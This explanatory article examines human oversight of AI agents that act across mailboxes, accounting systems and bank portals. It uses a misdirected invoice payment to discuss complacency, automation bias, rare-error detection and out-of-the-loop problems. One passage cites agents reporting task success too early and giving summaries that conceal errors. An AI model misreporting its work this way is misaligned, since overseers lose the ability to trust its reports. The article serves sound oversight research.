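# Human Oversight of Automated Actions Across Several Software Systems: Complacency, Checking and Audit Trails

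## Handing an outcome to an agent that works in several applications

A person oversees automation by setting limits on what a machine may do, noticing when it goes wrong and repairing the result, so that its actions match what the person wanted. Engineers have studied this kind of oversight since at least the 1960s in settings such as aircraft and power stations, where operators went from working the controls to watching a computer work them. In the past two years, the same arrangement has reached office and household software. An AI agent takes a goal from a person, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools. Some agents send commands directly to other programs, while computer-use agents operate an application through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would. In one task, an agent can read a mailbox, change an accounting record and send money, and the person who asked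 for the result may never open any of those systems. That person is still affected by the result and needs a way to check whether it is right.

### Operating an application and asking for a result

Someone who pays a bill by hand sees the invoice, then the supplier's record, then the bank's payment form with a name in it, and each screen shows the result of the last click. They learn from these screens without trying to, and have several chances to notice a wrong name. Someone who delegates the payment to an agent sees only the request and, some minutes later, a result.

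The usability specialist Nielsen (2023), in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, called this way of working "intent-based outcome specification", in which users tell the computer what they want and leave the method to it. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine agents that companies and researchers had announced in 2024 and 2025. A user of such an agent can specify an action ("click the back button") or state only the intention behind it, and can continue a conversation or make one request at the start and expect the agent to do the rest alone. The agent has to fill in more detail as the user's input approaches a single statement of intent.

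The details an agent fills in can matter more than the request itself. Nielsen's *Intent by Discovery* gives the example of a request to plan a trip to Chicago, which means little without a budget, a list of meetings that cannot move, and a rule on whether the agent may buy tickets or only prepare options. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of agents in a computational biology laboratory, describes this in terms of discretion, since the user hands over both the task and the judgment about how to do it. It uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the distance between what a user asks for and what an agent does. An agent can misread the goal when planning, and it can depart from a sound plan when acting.

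Users seem to know that they are badly placed to see this. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced agent users concrete scenarios in which an agent handled a task in a way its user had not expected. The participants rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. Those who had met a given failure before thought it easier to spot than those who only found it plausible. The researchers collected opinions and did not measure whether anyone caught a real error, but the ratings suggest that users may be more likely to miss the more severe failures.

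### Supervisory control and the four stages of automation

Supervisory control is the older name for the delegating person's job, which is to set goals for an automated system and monitor it instead of doing the task by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, their report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, trace the term to an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and then summarize what happened for the supervisor. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. The human's work becomes a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. A list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds a step between monitoring and intervening,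 which is to diagnose the problem.

Much of the 1984 account applies to AI agents almost unchanged. Because the system is complex and acts partly by itself, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in it, and might be unable to take in all the relevant facts even with full access to them. The supervisor also sees and acts only through the computer. As Sheridan and Hennessy observed, this can leave the supervisor unsure whether the computer is working closed-loop, sensing the effect of its actions and adjusting to it, or open-loop, issuing commands without that feedback. In a bank portal, an open-loop agent would just press "submit", while a closed-loop agent would also check whether the payment appeared in the list, yet both could send the user the same message.

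Researchers commonly describe how much of a task a machine has taken over using a scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each of these four stages separately, to any level from fully manual to fully automatic, and the overall extent is called the degree of automation. Accounts departments have long had partial automation. A scanner that reads the amount off an invoice does some of the first stage, and a rule that proposes a matching purchase order does some of the second, while a clerk still decides and pays. An agent with the right logins can do all four. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, and here the clerk's new job is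 to judge the outcome of an analysis they did not do.

### Forty invoices

Suppose a small company tells an agent to pay the month's 40 supplier invoices. The agent reads the invoices in a mailbox, matches each one to a purchase order in the accounting system, enters the payments in the bank's web portal and posts a summary in the team's chat.

Thirty-nine go to the right place. The last is an invoice for $1,840 from Oskell Print Services. The company also buys from another firm, Oskell Print Supplies, and when the agent searches the accounting system for "Oskell Print", it picks Oskell Print Supplies. That firm has an open order large enough to cover the amount, so no warning appears. The accounting system's payment list identifies suppliers by number, and the agent takes the bank details from the record under that number. After the run, the four systems hold the following:

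| System | Record after the run | Why it looks valid |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Invoice for $1,840 from Oskell Print Services | The invoice is genuine and the amount is right |
| Accounting system | $1,840 to supplier 2217, on an open order, marked as paid | The order covers the amount |
| Bank portal | $1,840 to Oskell Print Supplies | The company has paid this firm before |
| Chat | "40 invoices paid", with the total | The count and the total agree with the bank |

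This is a silent error, a mistake that triggers no warning and leaves a result that looks complete. Reconciliation, the comparison of records from separate systems, won't catch it if the bookkeeper compares only the accounting system with the bank, because those two agree to the cent. Someone has to compare the invoice in the mailbox with the bank record to notice that the names differ. Otherwise, the error surfaces weeks later, when Oskell Print Services asks to be paid.

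A clerk could make the same mistake, and people who enter 40 payments in an afternoon do. But the clerk would have just read the invoice, seen the two firms next to each other in the search results, and seen the payee's name again in the bank's form, while the person who delegated the task sees only the last row of the table.

The agent went wrong at the analysis stage, where it made a false match. Its decision to pay and the payment followed correctly from that match. A person who checks only the payment would find a familiar payee, a reasonable amount and a valid order number.

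### What several systems add

No screen shows the whole state of the run. Each system keeps an orderly record of its own part, but none records the relation that matters here, between the name on the invoice and the name on the payment. Other relevant facts may be outside all four systems. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for delegated work, lists dependencies on objects that the interface does not show among the things an agent must discover while it works. If a purchasing manager has agreed by phone to hold back a payment until a faulty delivery is replaced, neither the agent nor the person reading its summary will find that agreement in the accounting system.

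An error made in one system also appears as fact in the next. In the accounting system, the agent guessed between two possible matches. In the bank portal, that guess appeared as supplier 2217 with a stored account number, and a payment form has no field for uncertainty. The chat summary then repeated the total. The three records now agree, and a reader could easily mistake this for three separate confirmations, though all three come from the same guess.

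A run can also stop partway through. If the bank logs the agent out after the 23rd payment, the accounting system may show 23 invoices as paid, or all 40 if the agent marked them in one batch beforehand. Restarting from the beginning could pay 23 suppliers twice. Within a single database, programmers prevent partial updates with a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. That guarantee doesn't normally extend across a mailbox, a bank and a chat service that belong to different companies.

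Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a tool for tasks of this kind. In their example, someone postpones a project briefing by a day, and the agent has to update the calendar and the notice to the team without changing a flight that is already booked. They acknowledge that their software can check what the applications display but cannot access their full state or undo changes in all of them together. It therefore labels each action as reversible, compensatable (a further action can make up for it) or irreversible. In the invoice run, someone can probably delete the chat message, and the bookkeeper can correct the ledger with a counter-entry. The $1,840 is in another firm's account, and the company will have to ask for it back.

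Yang and colleagues also point out that, with existing agents, judging whether a task is complete often depends on the agent's own report. Agents frequently report success too early because they assume that finishing their steps has changed the application. The Oskell case is worse in one way. The agent did make 40 payments and its summary is accurate, but nothing in the summary would help a reader find the wrong payment.

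Finally, the logs may show the wrong actor. An agent that signs in with a clerk's password will usually appear in the bank's records as the clerk. Consumer products already work this way. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can now sign in to websites through a password manager. Agents can also have separate identities. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon get their own email addresses. Unless the agent has some such identity, the clerk's company cannot build an audit trail, a lasting record of who or what took each action and on whose authority, from the bank's log alone.

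### Before, during and after

A person can oversee an agent at three moments. Passi and Singh call them steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

Steering comes before the run. The company could limit the agent to payments under a certain amount, or require that the bank details on an invoice match those in the supplier's record. The second rule would have stopped the Oskell payment, if the invoice carried its sender's bank details, but someone had to think of it beforehand, when the need for it was much less obvious. Monitoring takes place during the run, when a person watches the steps or answers approval prompts, which are requests to allow one action before the agent takes it. An error is still easy to correct at this point, but the person has to recognise it as fast as the agent works. Auditing comes after the run, when there is time to compare the mailbox with the bank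 but the money has already gone.

The 1984 cycle of supervisory control has no separate step for inspecting finished work. It may have had little need for one in a power station, which keeps running while its operators watch. An invoice run can finish before anyone looks, so much of the oversight of office agents depends on checking the finished work.

Passi and Singh argue that at all three moments a person needs to know what the agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control it, and be able to intervene in time. They observe that builders mostly provide ways to intervene, along with some control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a record of the agent's actions that a user can follow. A pause button is little help to someone who cannot tell when to press it. They also warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because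 its users grow complacent.

### Agents in use at the end of 2026

Agents that act across applications are now consumer products. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers to its Pro plan. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on December 2, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and listed them as on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations. In one OpenAI example, a Dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge reports that US subscribers can also approve purchases that a Dot proposes.

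Meta released a rival, Muse, on September 8. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer use it regularly: internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed more than 3 million people giving the agent at least one prompt a week within weeks of the launch. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of the people who set Muse up use it daily, and that they connect it to their email and calendars and buy things through it, according to remarks relayed by Сизов (2026) in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps to complete, which would give the company a stake in purchases going through (Osmonbekov, 2026,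 *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

These figures count people and accounts. They don't show how many tasks run through several systems, or how many of those tasks involve anything as consequential as a company's payments. Meanwhile, some products require fewer decisions from their users. In an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions in most of its Claude apps, on three of its paid plans, would by default send each action to an automated check instead of to the user.

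## Why people check a reliable system less

Comparing the Oskell invoice with the bank record would have shown two different names. In the agent's first month, a careful bookkeeper might well compare all 40 invoices with the bank records. After five months and 200 correct payments, the same bookkeeper may open only three or four a month. Human-factors researchers use the term automation complacency for checking an automated system less than its risk of error warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Whether this bookkeeper is complacent or sensible depends on how much checking the risk warrants, and researchers have disagreed for more than 20 years about how to determine the right amount.

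### How checking fades

Complacency usually starts when the person responsible for checking has other work to do. The bookkeeper also has to finish a payroll and call suppliers back. An unfinished payroll causes trouble the same day, while a skipped check usually causes none. Most users of AI agents are in a similar position. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that the person overseeing the agent is also trying to get something done with it.

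Each check that finds no problems makes the next one seem less worthwhile. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of how people oversee agents (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one interviewee described examining an AI system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The checks also get shallower. A bookkeeper may start by opening the invoices, then move to scanning the accounting system's list of payments, and later just read the total in the chat. Each check takes less time than the last and relies more on what the agent itself recorded.

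Eventually a wrong payment goes out and the bookkeeper misses it, so the system still appears to have worked. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation failed only twice, missing one target and raising one false alarm. The missed target was noticed by 34% of participants and the false alarm by 67%. Trust fell among people who caught the failures and rose among those who didn't. Missing an error can therefore make a person more inclined to skip the next check.

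### The experiments on complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it caught, was either about 56% or about 88%. It stayed constant for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

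After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout noticed about 33% of the routine's failures, against about 82% for the people whose automation kept changing. Some people in the first group had a routine that missed more than 40% of malfunctions, so steady behaviour seems to make people less watchful even when the automation isn't very good. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which describes a questionnaire for measuring this tendency, cites other research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the monitoring by hand.

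When participants only had to monitor, with no steering or fuel tasks, they caught failures very efficiently and the reliability pattern made no difference. A bookkeeper with no other work might therefore catch most wrong payments, but few companies would buy an agent and then assign a bookkeeper only to monitor it.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute complacency to how people divide their attention. When tasks compete, people attend more to the ones they do by hand and less to the automated one. The review found that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. These findings make sense if competition for attention is the cause, because experts also have limited attention and often have more tasks competing for it.

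The controlled part of *Looks Fine to Me* is one of the closest tests of these ideas with an AI agent. Thirty-six people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one that passed the automatic checks but had a silent defect, and one that visibly failed the checks. Although the instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants found and fixed just 28% of the silent defects in the first round. After seeing the results of their first three tasks, they fixed 51% in the second round.

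Visible failures seemed to revive participants' attention only briefly. They fixed 50% of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall Dissanayake and colleagues found almost no difference between silent defects that came before a visible failure (39% fixed) and those that came after one (40%). The sessions also contained no long run of successes, so they can't show complacency building up over months. But if one correct task can undo most of the effect of a failure, a visible failure each month would do little to keep a bookkeeper attentive if they also see 39 correct payments that month.

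Participants had little sense of when they were missing something. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they left a silent defect in place. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Frequent users of agents did no better than occasional users, but advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners.

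### Accepting the machine's answer

A person can also look at the right information and still go along with the machine. This is automation bias, the tendency to favor an automated system's output or actions over other available evidence. It differs from complacency, which concerns how much someone checks.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alert, and an error of commission when they follow the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it. The bookkeeper makes an error of omission by letting the Oskell payment through because no warning appeared. The bookkeeper would make an error of commission if the agent proposed merging the two Oskell records as duplicates and the bookkeeper agreed even though the screen showed two different bank accounts.

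*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared two groups in a simulated flight task. Both had gauges that were always right, and one group also had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The group with the aid did worse on events where the aid failed. When it failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for the group with only the gauges. When it gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it in about 65% of cases.

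Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Some experiments, however, have reduced it by holding people accountable for their accuracy. They see attention as central to automation bias too. A person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, and an observer would then find it hard to tell complacency from automation bias. This casts doubt on the advice to "double-check important information" that often accompanies AI products, since it is an instruction and does not free up attention.

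### Long watches and rare errors

Even someone who does nothing but check gets worse at it over time. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* explains that it comes from time on watch, whereas complacency comes from experience with a reliable system. Someone who reviews 40 invoices in one sitting is more prone to the vigilance decrement than someone who reviews two a day, and a similar decline appears over a session of approval prompts.

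Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for a target in pictures somewhat like the images airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people give up each search sooner as they repeatedly answer "no target" correctly. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people who rarely see a target also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they require stronger evidence before saying "yes".

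The effect has not appeared in every experiment. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar search with 20 people and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing a key. As targets became rare, misses rose from 10% to 31% among people who could not make corrections and from 4% to 10% among those who could. The second increase was not statistically significant in a group of that size. The researchers concluded that people had often seen the rare target but had pressed "no" out of habit. They also cited a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity.

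Later work has mostly supported Wolfe and colleagues. The 2026 paper *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and calls the effect hard to reduce. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs found a stronger effect across millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

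People miss many rare targets even when they know how rare the targets are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells before each block of images, yet when that proportion was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking the majority answer of seven people raised the miss rate slightly, because a majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters only when each of them is right more than half the time.

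Some of those misses may have been reasonable. If every mistake counts the same, someone who is unsure about a cell should usually answer "healthy" when nine in ten cells are healthy. The stakes are different for someone checking payments, because a missed error can cost hundreds of dollars, while a false alarm only means looking at an invoice again. Stakes seem to matter, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the effect of rarity.

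Comparing two names in known places is also easier than finding a knife in a cluttered X-ray image, so these miss rates probably overstate how often a bookkeeper would miss a mismatch when comparing an invoice with a payment. They are more relevant to someone skimming a list of payments for anything odd.

### When looking less makes sense

In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that researchers had been diagnosing complacency wrongly, because a missed failure does not prove it. Someone monitoring several things has to look away from each of them some of the time, and can miss a failure then even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would check and then show that the real one checked less often. By that standard, checking a reliable system less often may be the right thing to do.

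Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applied the model to earlier experimental data. The best strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others, which fits the complacency account. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. People still miss more failures when the automation's reliability is constant, but growing trust may not be the whole explanation.

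For the invoices, the standard is simple enough to write down. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the payment is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss that catching it prevents, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose that comparing an invoice with the bank record takes two minutes and costs $1 in wages, and that it catches 90% of wrong payees. Suppose also that a wrong payment costs the company $300 on average, counting the time spent getting the money back and the cases where it never comes back. The check breaks even when p is 1 ÷ (0.9 × 300), or about one error in 270 payments.

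If the agent gets one payment in 40 wrong, as it did in the Oskell run, each $1 check is worth $6.75. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the check is worth 27 cents, and a bookkeeper is right to skip it. But even at that error rate, checking a $1,840 payment that the company could never recover is worth $1.66. A sensible bookkeeper would therefore stop checking routine payments to established suppliers but keep checking large ones to new suppliers, while a complacent one would stop checking both.

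The formula also shows why effort alone is a poor measure of oversight. Comparing the accounting system with the bank has a d of zero for the Oskell error, because both hold the same wrong supplier. Even a careful comparison can't catch that error, whatever the error rate.

People also choose how long to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which each minute has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. Checking saves time on average only if the error rate is above a threshold. That threshold is the average time needed to find an error divided by the extra time a missed error takes to fix compared with a caught one. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing a caught one takes ten and fixing a missed one takes 600, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. In the model, a person should not check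 at all below the threshold, and should check for longer as the error rate rises above it.

In this model, overestimating the agent's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. With the same numbers and an error rate well above the threshold, someone who thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the effects of missed errors are included. Someone who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses only about seven. Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers in place of people. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each document and let a wrong one through 22.5% of the time, compared with never when it had the true rate. People might react less strongly, but in both the model and the experiment the overconfident checker looks more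 productive until someone finds the errors.

### Why experience is a poor guide to rare errors

So the case for checking less depends on knowing p, which a bookkeeper mostly has to estimate from experience. Suppose the true rate is one wrong payment in 200. The $1 check is then worth making, because it saves $1.35 on average. If a company makes 120 payments in its first three months with the agent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.995 to the power of 120, or about 55%. More than half of such companies would therefore see no errors in the first quarter, even with perfect checking of every payment. If hurried bookkeepers noticed only half of the errors, about 74% of the companies would report none.

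People also tend to draw the wrong conclusion from small samples. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), in *Decisions from experience and the effect of rare events in risky choice*, found that people who learned the odds of a gamble by trying it out chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. People who read a description of the same odds tended to do the opposite. An agent's user usually has to learn from experience, because a company that installs an agent seldom gets an error rate for its own suppliers and accounting system. Feedback is also slow. The real Oskell Print Services may take weeks to ask for its money, and by then the bookkeeper has seen another batch of payments that seemed correct.

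Many checks must come back clean before stopping is justified. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule of thumb: if k checked cases in a row contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3 ÷ k, with 95% confidence. To show that the agent's error rate is below the break-even rate of one in 270, the bookkeeper would need about 810 clean payments in a row, which would take roughly 20 months at 40 a month. For unrecoverable payments of $1,840, where the break-even rate is about one in 1,650, it would take around ten years. The agent's developer will almost certainly have replaced the underlying model before then, and the old record is weak evidence about the new model.

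### Fewer errors, with a smaller share caught

A person who checks a reliable agent less may still end up with better results than someone who watches a poor one closely. The expected number of undetected errors is

N × p × (1 − d)

where N is the number of payments, p is the error rate and d is now the detection rate, the share of all real errors that the checker catches. If the bookkeeper skips an invoice, its error counts as undetected. The detection rates below are invented for illustration.

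| Situation | Payments (N) | Error rate (p) | Errors | Detection rate (d) | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, close checking | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Better agent, light checking | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Better agent, no checking | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Better agent, three times the work | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 30% | 21 |

With the better agent, the bookkeeper catches 30% of errors, down from 80%, yet fewer wrong payments get through. The bookkeeper used to miss a fifth of errors, and the better agent makes only a fifth as many, so even if the bookkeeper stopped checking, no more wrong payments would get through than before. A low detection rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a company's oversight has got worse.

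But the gain is easy to lose. In Lijo's model, someone who knows the agent's error rate and perfectly adjusts their checking to it checks less as the agent improves. The work gets faster, but the same average number of errors per 1,000 tasks gets through until the agent is good enough to leave alone. A company that trusts its agent will also tend to give it more work, and in the last row of the table that alone triples the number of undetected errors.

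The remaining errors may also be of a different kind. A developer can most easily fix mistakes that people notice and report, so an improved agent may make fewer obvious errors but nearly as many that go unnoticed. If the unnoticed errors are also the expensive ones, as the agent users in *Babysitting AI Agents* seemed to fear, their total cost can rise even as their number falls. For example, ten undetected errors at $50 each cost $500, while seven at $300 each cost $2,100.

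## What people lose when they no longer do the work

Three weeks after the run, Oskell Print Services calls to ask for its $1,840, but the accounting system shows the invoice as paid. Someone who had entered the payment by hand might remember the two similar names and guess what happened. This bookkeeper never saw the search results and may not know that there are two Oskells. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who haven't done a task themselves for a while are less able to notice a failure and take over. Paying more attention doesn't solve the problem, because the bookkeeper lacks knowledge that used to come from doing the work.

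*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four effects of removing people from direct control: their vigilance declines, they become complacent, they lose track of what the system is doing, and they lose the skill to do the task by hand. The first two are failures of attention. All four can harm performance while the automation works, but they do more harm when it fails.

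### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person was expected to take over when something went wrong. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the rest. This is usually watching the computer and dealing with emergencies, both of which depend on knowledge that operators used to get from the tasks the computer now does.

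An operator who takes over also needs to be better than average, because something has usually gone wrong already and routine actions may not work. But that operator is likely to be out of practice and to know little about the plant's current state. In manually controlled plants, operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. According to Bainbridge, this gave them predictions and decisions they could use later, not just a list of readings. A bookkeeper who pays invoices by hand learns similar things, such as that one supplier's last bill was wrong and a corrected one is on its way.

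Ironically, a company that installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge argued that a person can't check in real time that a computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem "acceptable". The Oskell payment would seem acceptable. Invoice payments are easier to check than the running of a chemical plant, because a bookkeeper can check the agent's work afterwards and needs no special expertise to compare two names. The irony is stronger when people give an agent work they couldn't have done themselves.

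Two of Bainbridge's smaller observations also apply to office agents. One is that making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The other is that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so she advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot didn't notice the problem until the autopilot failed and the plane fell thousands of feet. An agent does something similar if it can't find a purchase order and keeps searching until another one fits, because the run finishes and the bookkeeper never learns that an order was missing.

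### Seeing, understanding and predicting

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into these three levels. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), published when Endsley was the service's chief scientist, describes them as having the data, understanding the data in light of one's goals, and projecting future events.

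In the invoice run, a bookkeeper at the first level sees that $1,840 went to supplier 2217. At the second level, they know that supplier 2217 is Oskell Print Supplies and that the invoice came from a different firm. At the third, they expect a call from the unpaid firm and realise that the agent may make the same mistake next month. Someone can read every line of the payment list and still reach only the first level.

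Slides from a 2021 presentation to the National Academies in the United States use Endsley's levels of awareness to distinguish complacency from the out-of-the-loop problem. People who lose awareness at the first level have stopped looking at the process, so they don't notice the failure. Those who lose it at the second level don't understand what the automation is doing when it fails, and they step in too late, do the wrong thing or do nothing.

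An experiment published in 1995 found a loss at the second level. People made navigation decisions with varying degrees of automation from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions using stored rules. With more automation, they took in the basic information about as well as people who worked by hand, but they understood less of what it meant. When the expert system failed, people with low awareness took longer to make decisions, and the delay was greatest after full automation. A lapse of attention is a poor explanation, since these people had seen the information. The researchers preferred the explanation that people had moved from actively working out an answer to passively accepting one. This fits the generation effect, a common finding in memory research that people remember things better when they have produced them themselves.

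If that explanation is right, it matters which part of a task a machine takes over. Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, with 30 students who had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. In some trials, the automation stopped three times and the students worked by hand for a minute. In others, the screen froze and they answered questions about what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next. The students handled the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They handled fewer when the computer also helped devise strategies.

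For invoices, this would mean that the bookkeeper matches each invoice to a supplier and the agent enters the payments. The bookkeeper would then see both Oskells when choosing between them. However, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which also compared ten levels, found that having automation carry out a task helped while the automation worked but made recovery worse after it failed.

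### Does more automation make failures worse?

The lumberjack effect is the idea that more automation improves normal work but makes failures worse. It is named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that their group tested this idea in a meta-analysis combining 18 earlier studies, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

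For each study, the researchers ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated and compared this order with the order of the results. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that each step up in automation brought better results, and −1 that each step brought worse ones. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after people had to take over from failed automation. It was −0.29 for situation awareness, but the findings varied. Awareness fell with more automation in five studies, showed no relation to it in four and rose in two. These correlations measure how consistently results improved or worsened as automation increased, not how large the losses were.

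The trade-off looked much stronger in studies that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also recommends or selects an action, where the correlation with performance after failure was −0.90. An agent that pays invoices does far more than analyse information. However, only two of the six studies behind this comparison measured performance after failure, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems.

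Most of the 18 studies also used students doing simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested whether the effect would hold in realistic work. Licensed nuclear operating crews followed realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant, with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, which would make data from simple tasks a poor basis for predictions about a power plant.

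In their reply, Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, but they don't accept the nuclear study as a fair test. In that study, a valve in the plant failed, but the automation, a computer system that supported crews as they ran test procedures, never did. A working support system might well help people deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the support system itself breaks down or gives wrong advice.

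Wickens and colleagues also object to how the study measured awareness. Operators reported which readings were important in a given situation, but someone could know that from training without knowing whether a particular valve was open. The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the lumberjack pattern. The study also did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it might have missed a real difference in how they handled failures. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for complex work.

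Neither side tested anything much like the invoice run. The Oskell error is a failure of the automation itself, so the nuclear result offers little reassurance about it. But a bookkeeper who has dealt with the same suppliers for ten years knows far more about the task than a student who has just learned to clear boxes from a screen, so the laboratory results may exaggerate how much that bookkeeper would struggle. The bookkeeper also has days to work out what happened, which helps most if they know where to look, while many of the experiments measured how people coped in the first minutes after a failure.

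### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground on a shoal off Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. *On Your Watch: Automation on the Bridge* uses the events before the grounding to examine how automation changes navigation. These events are also a good example of an error spreading through connected systems.

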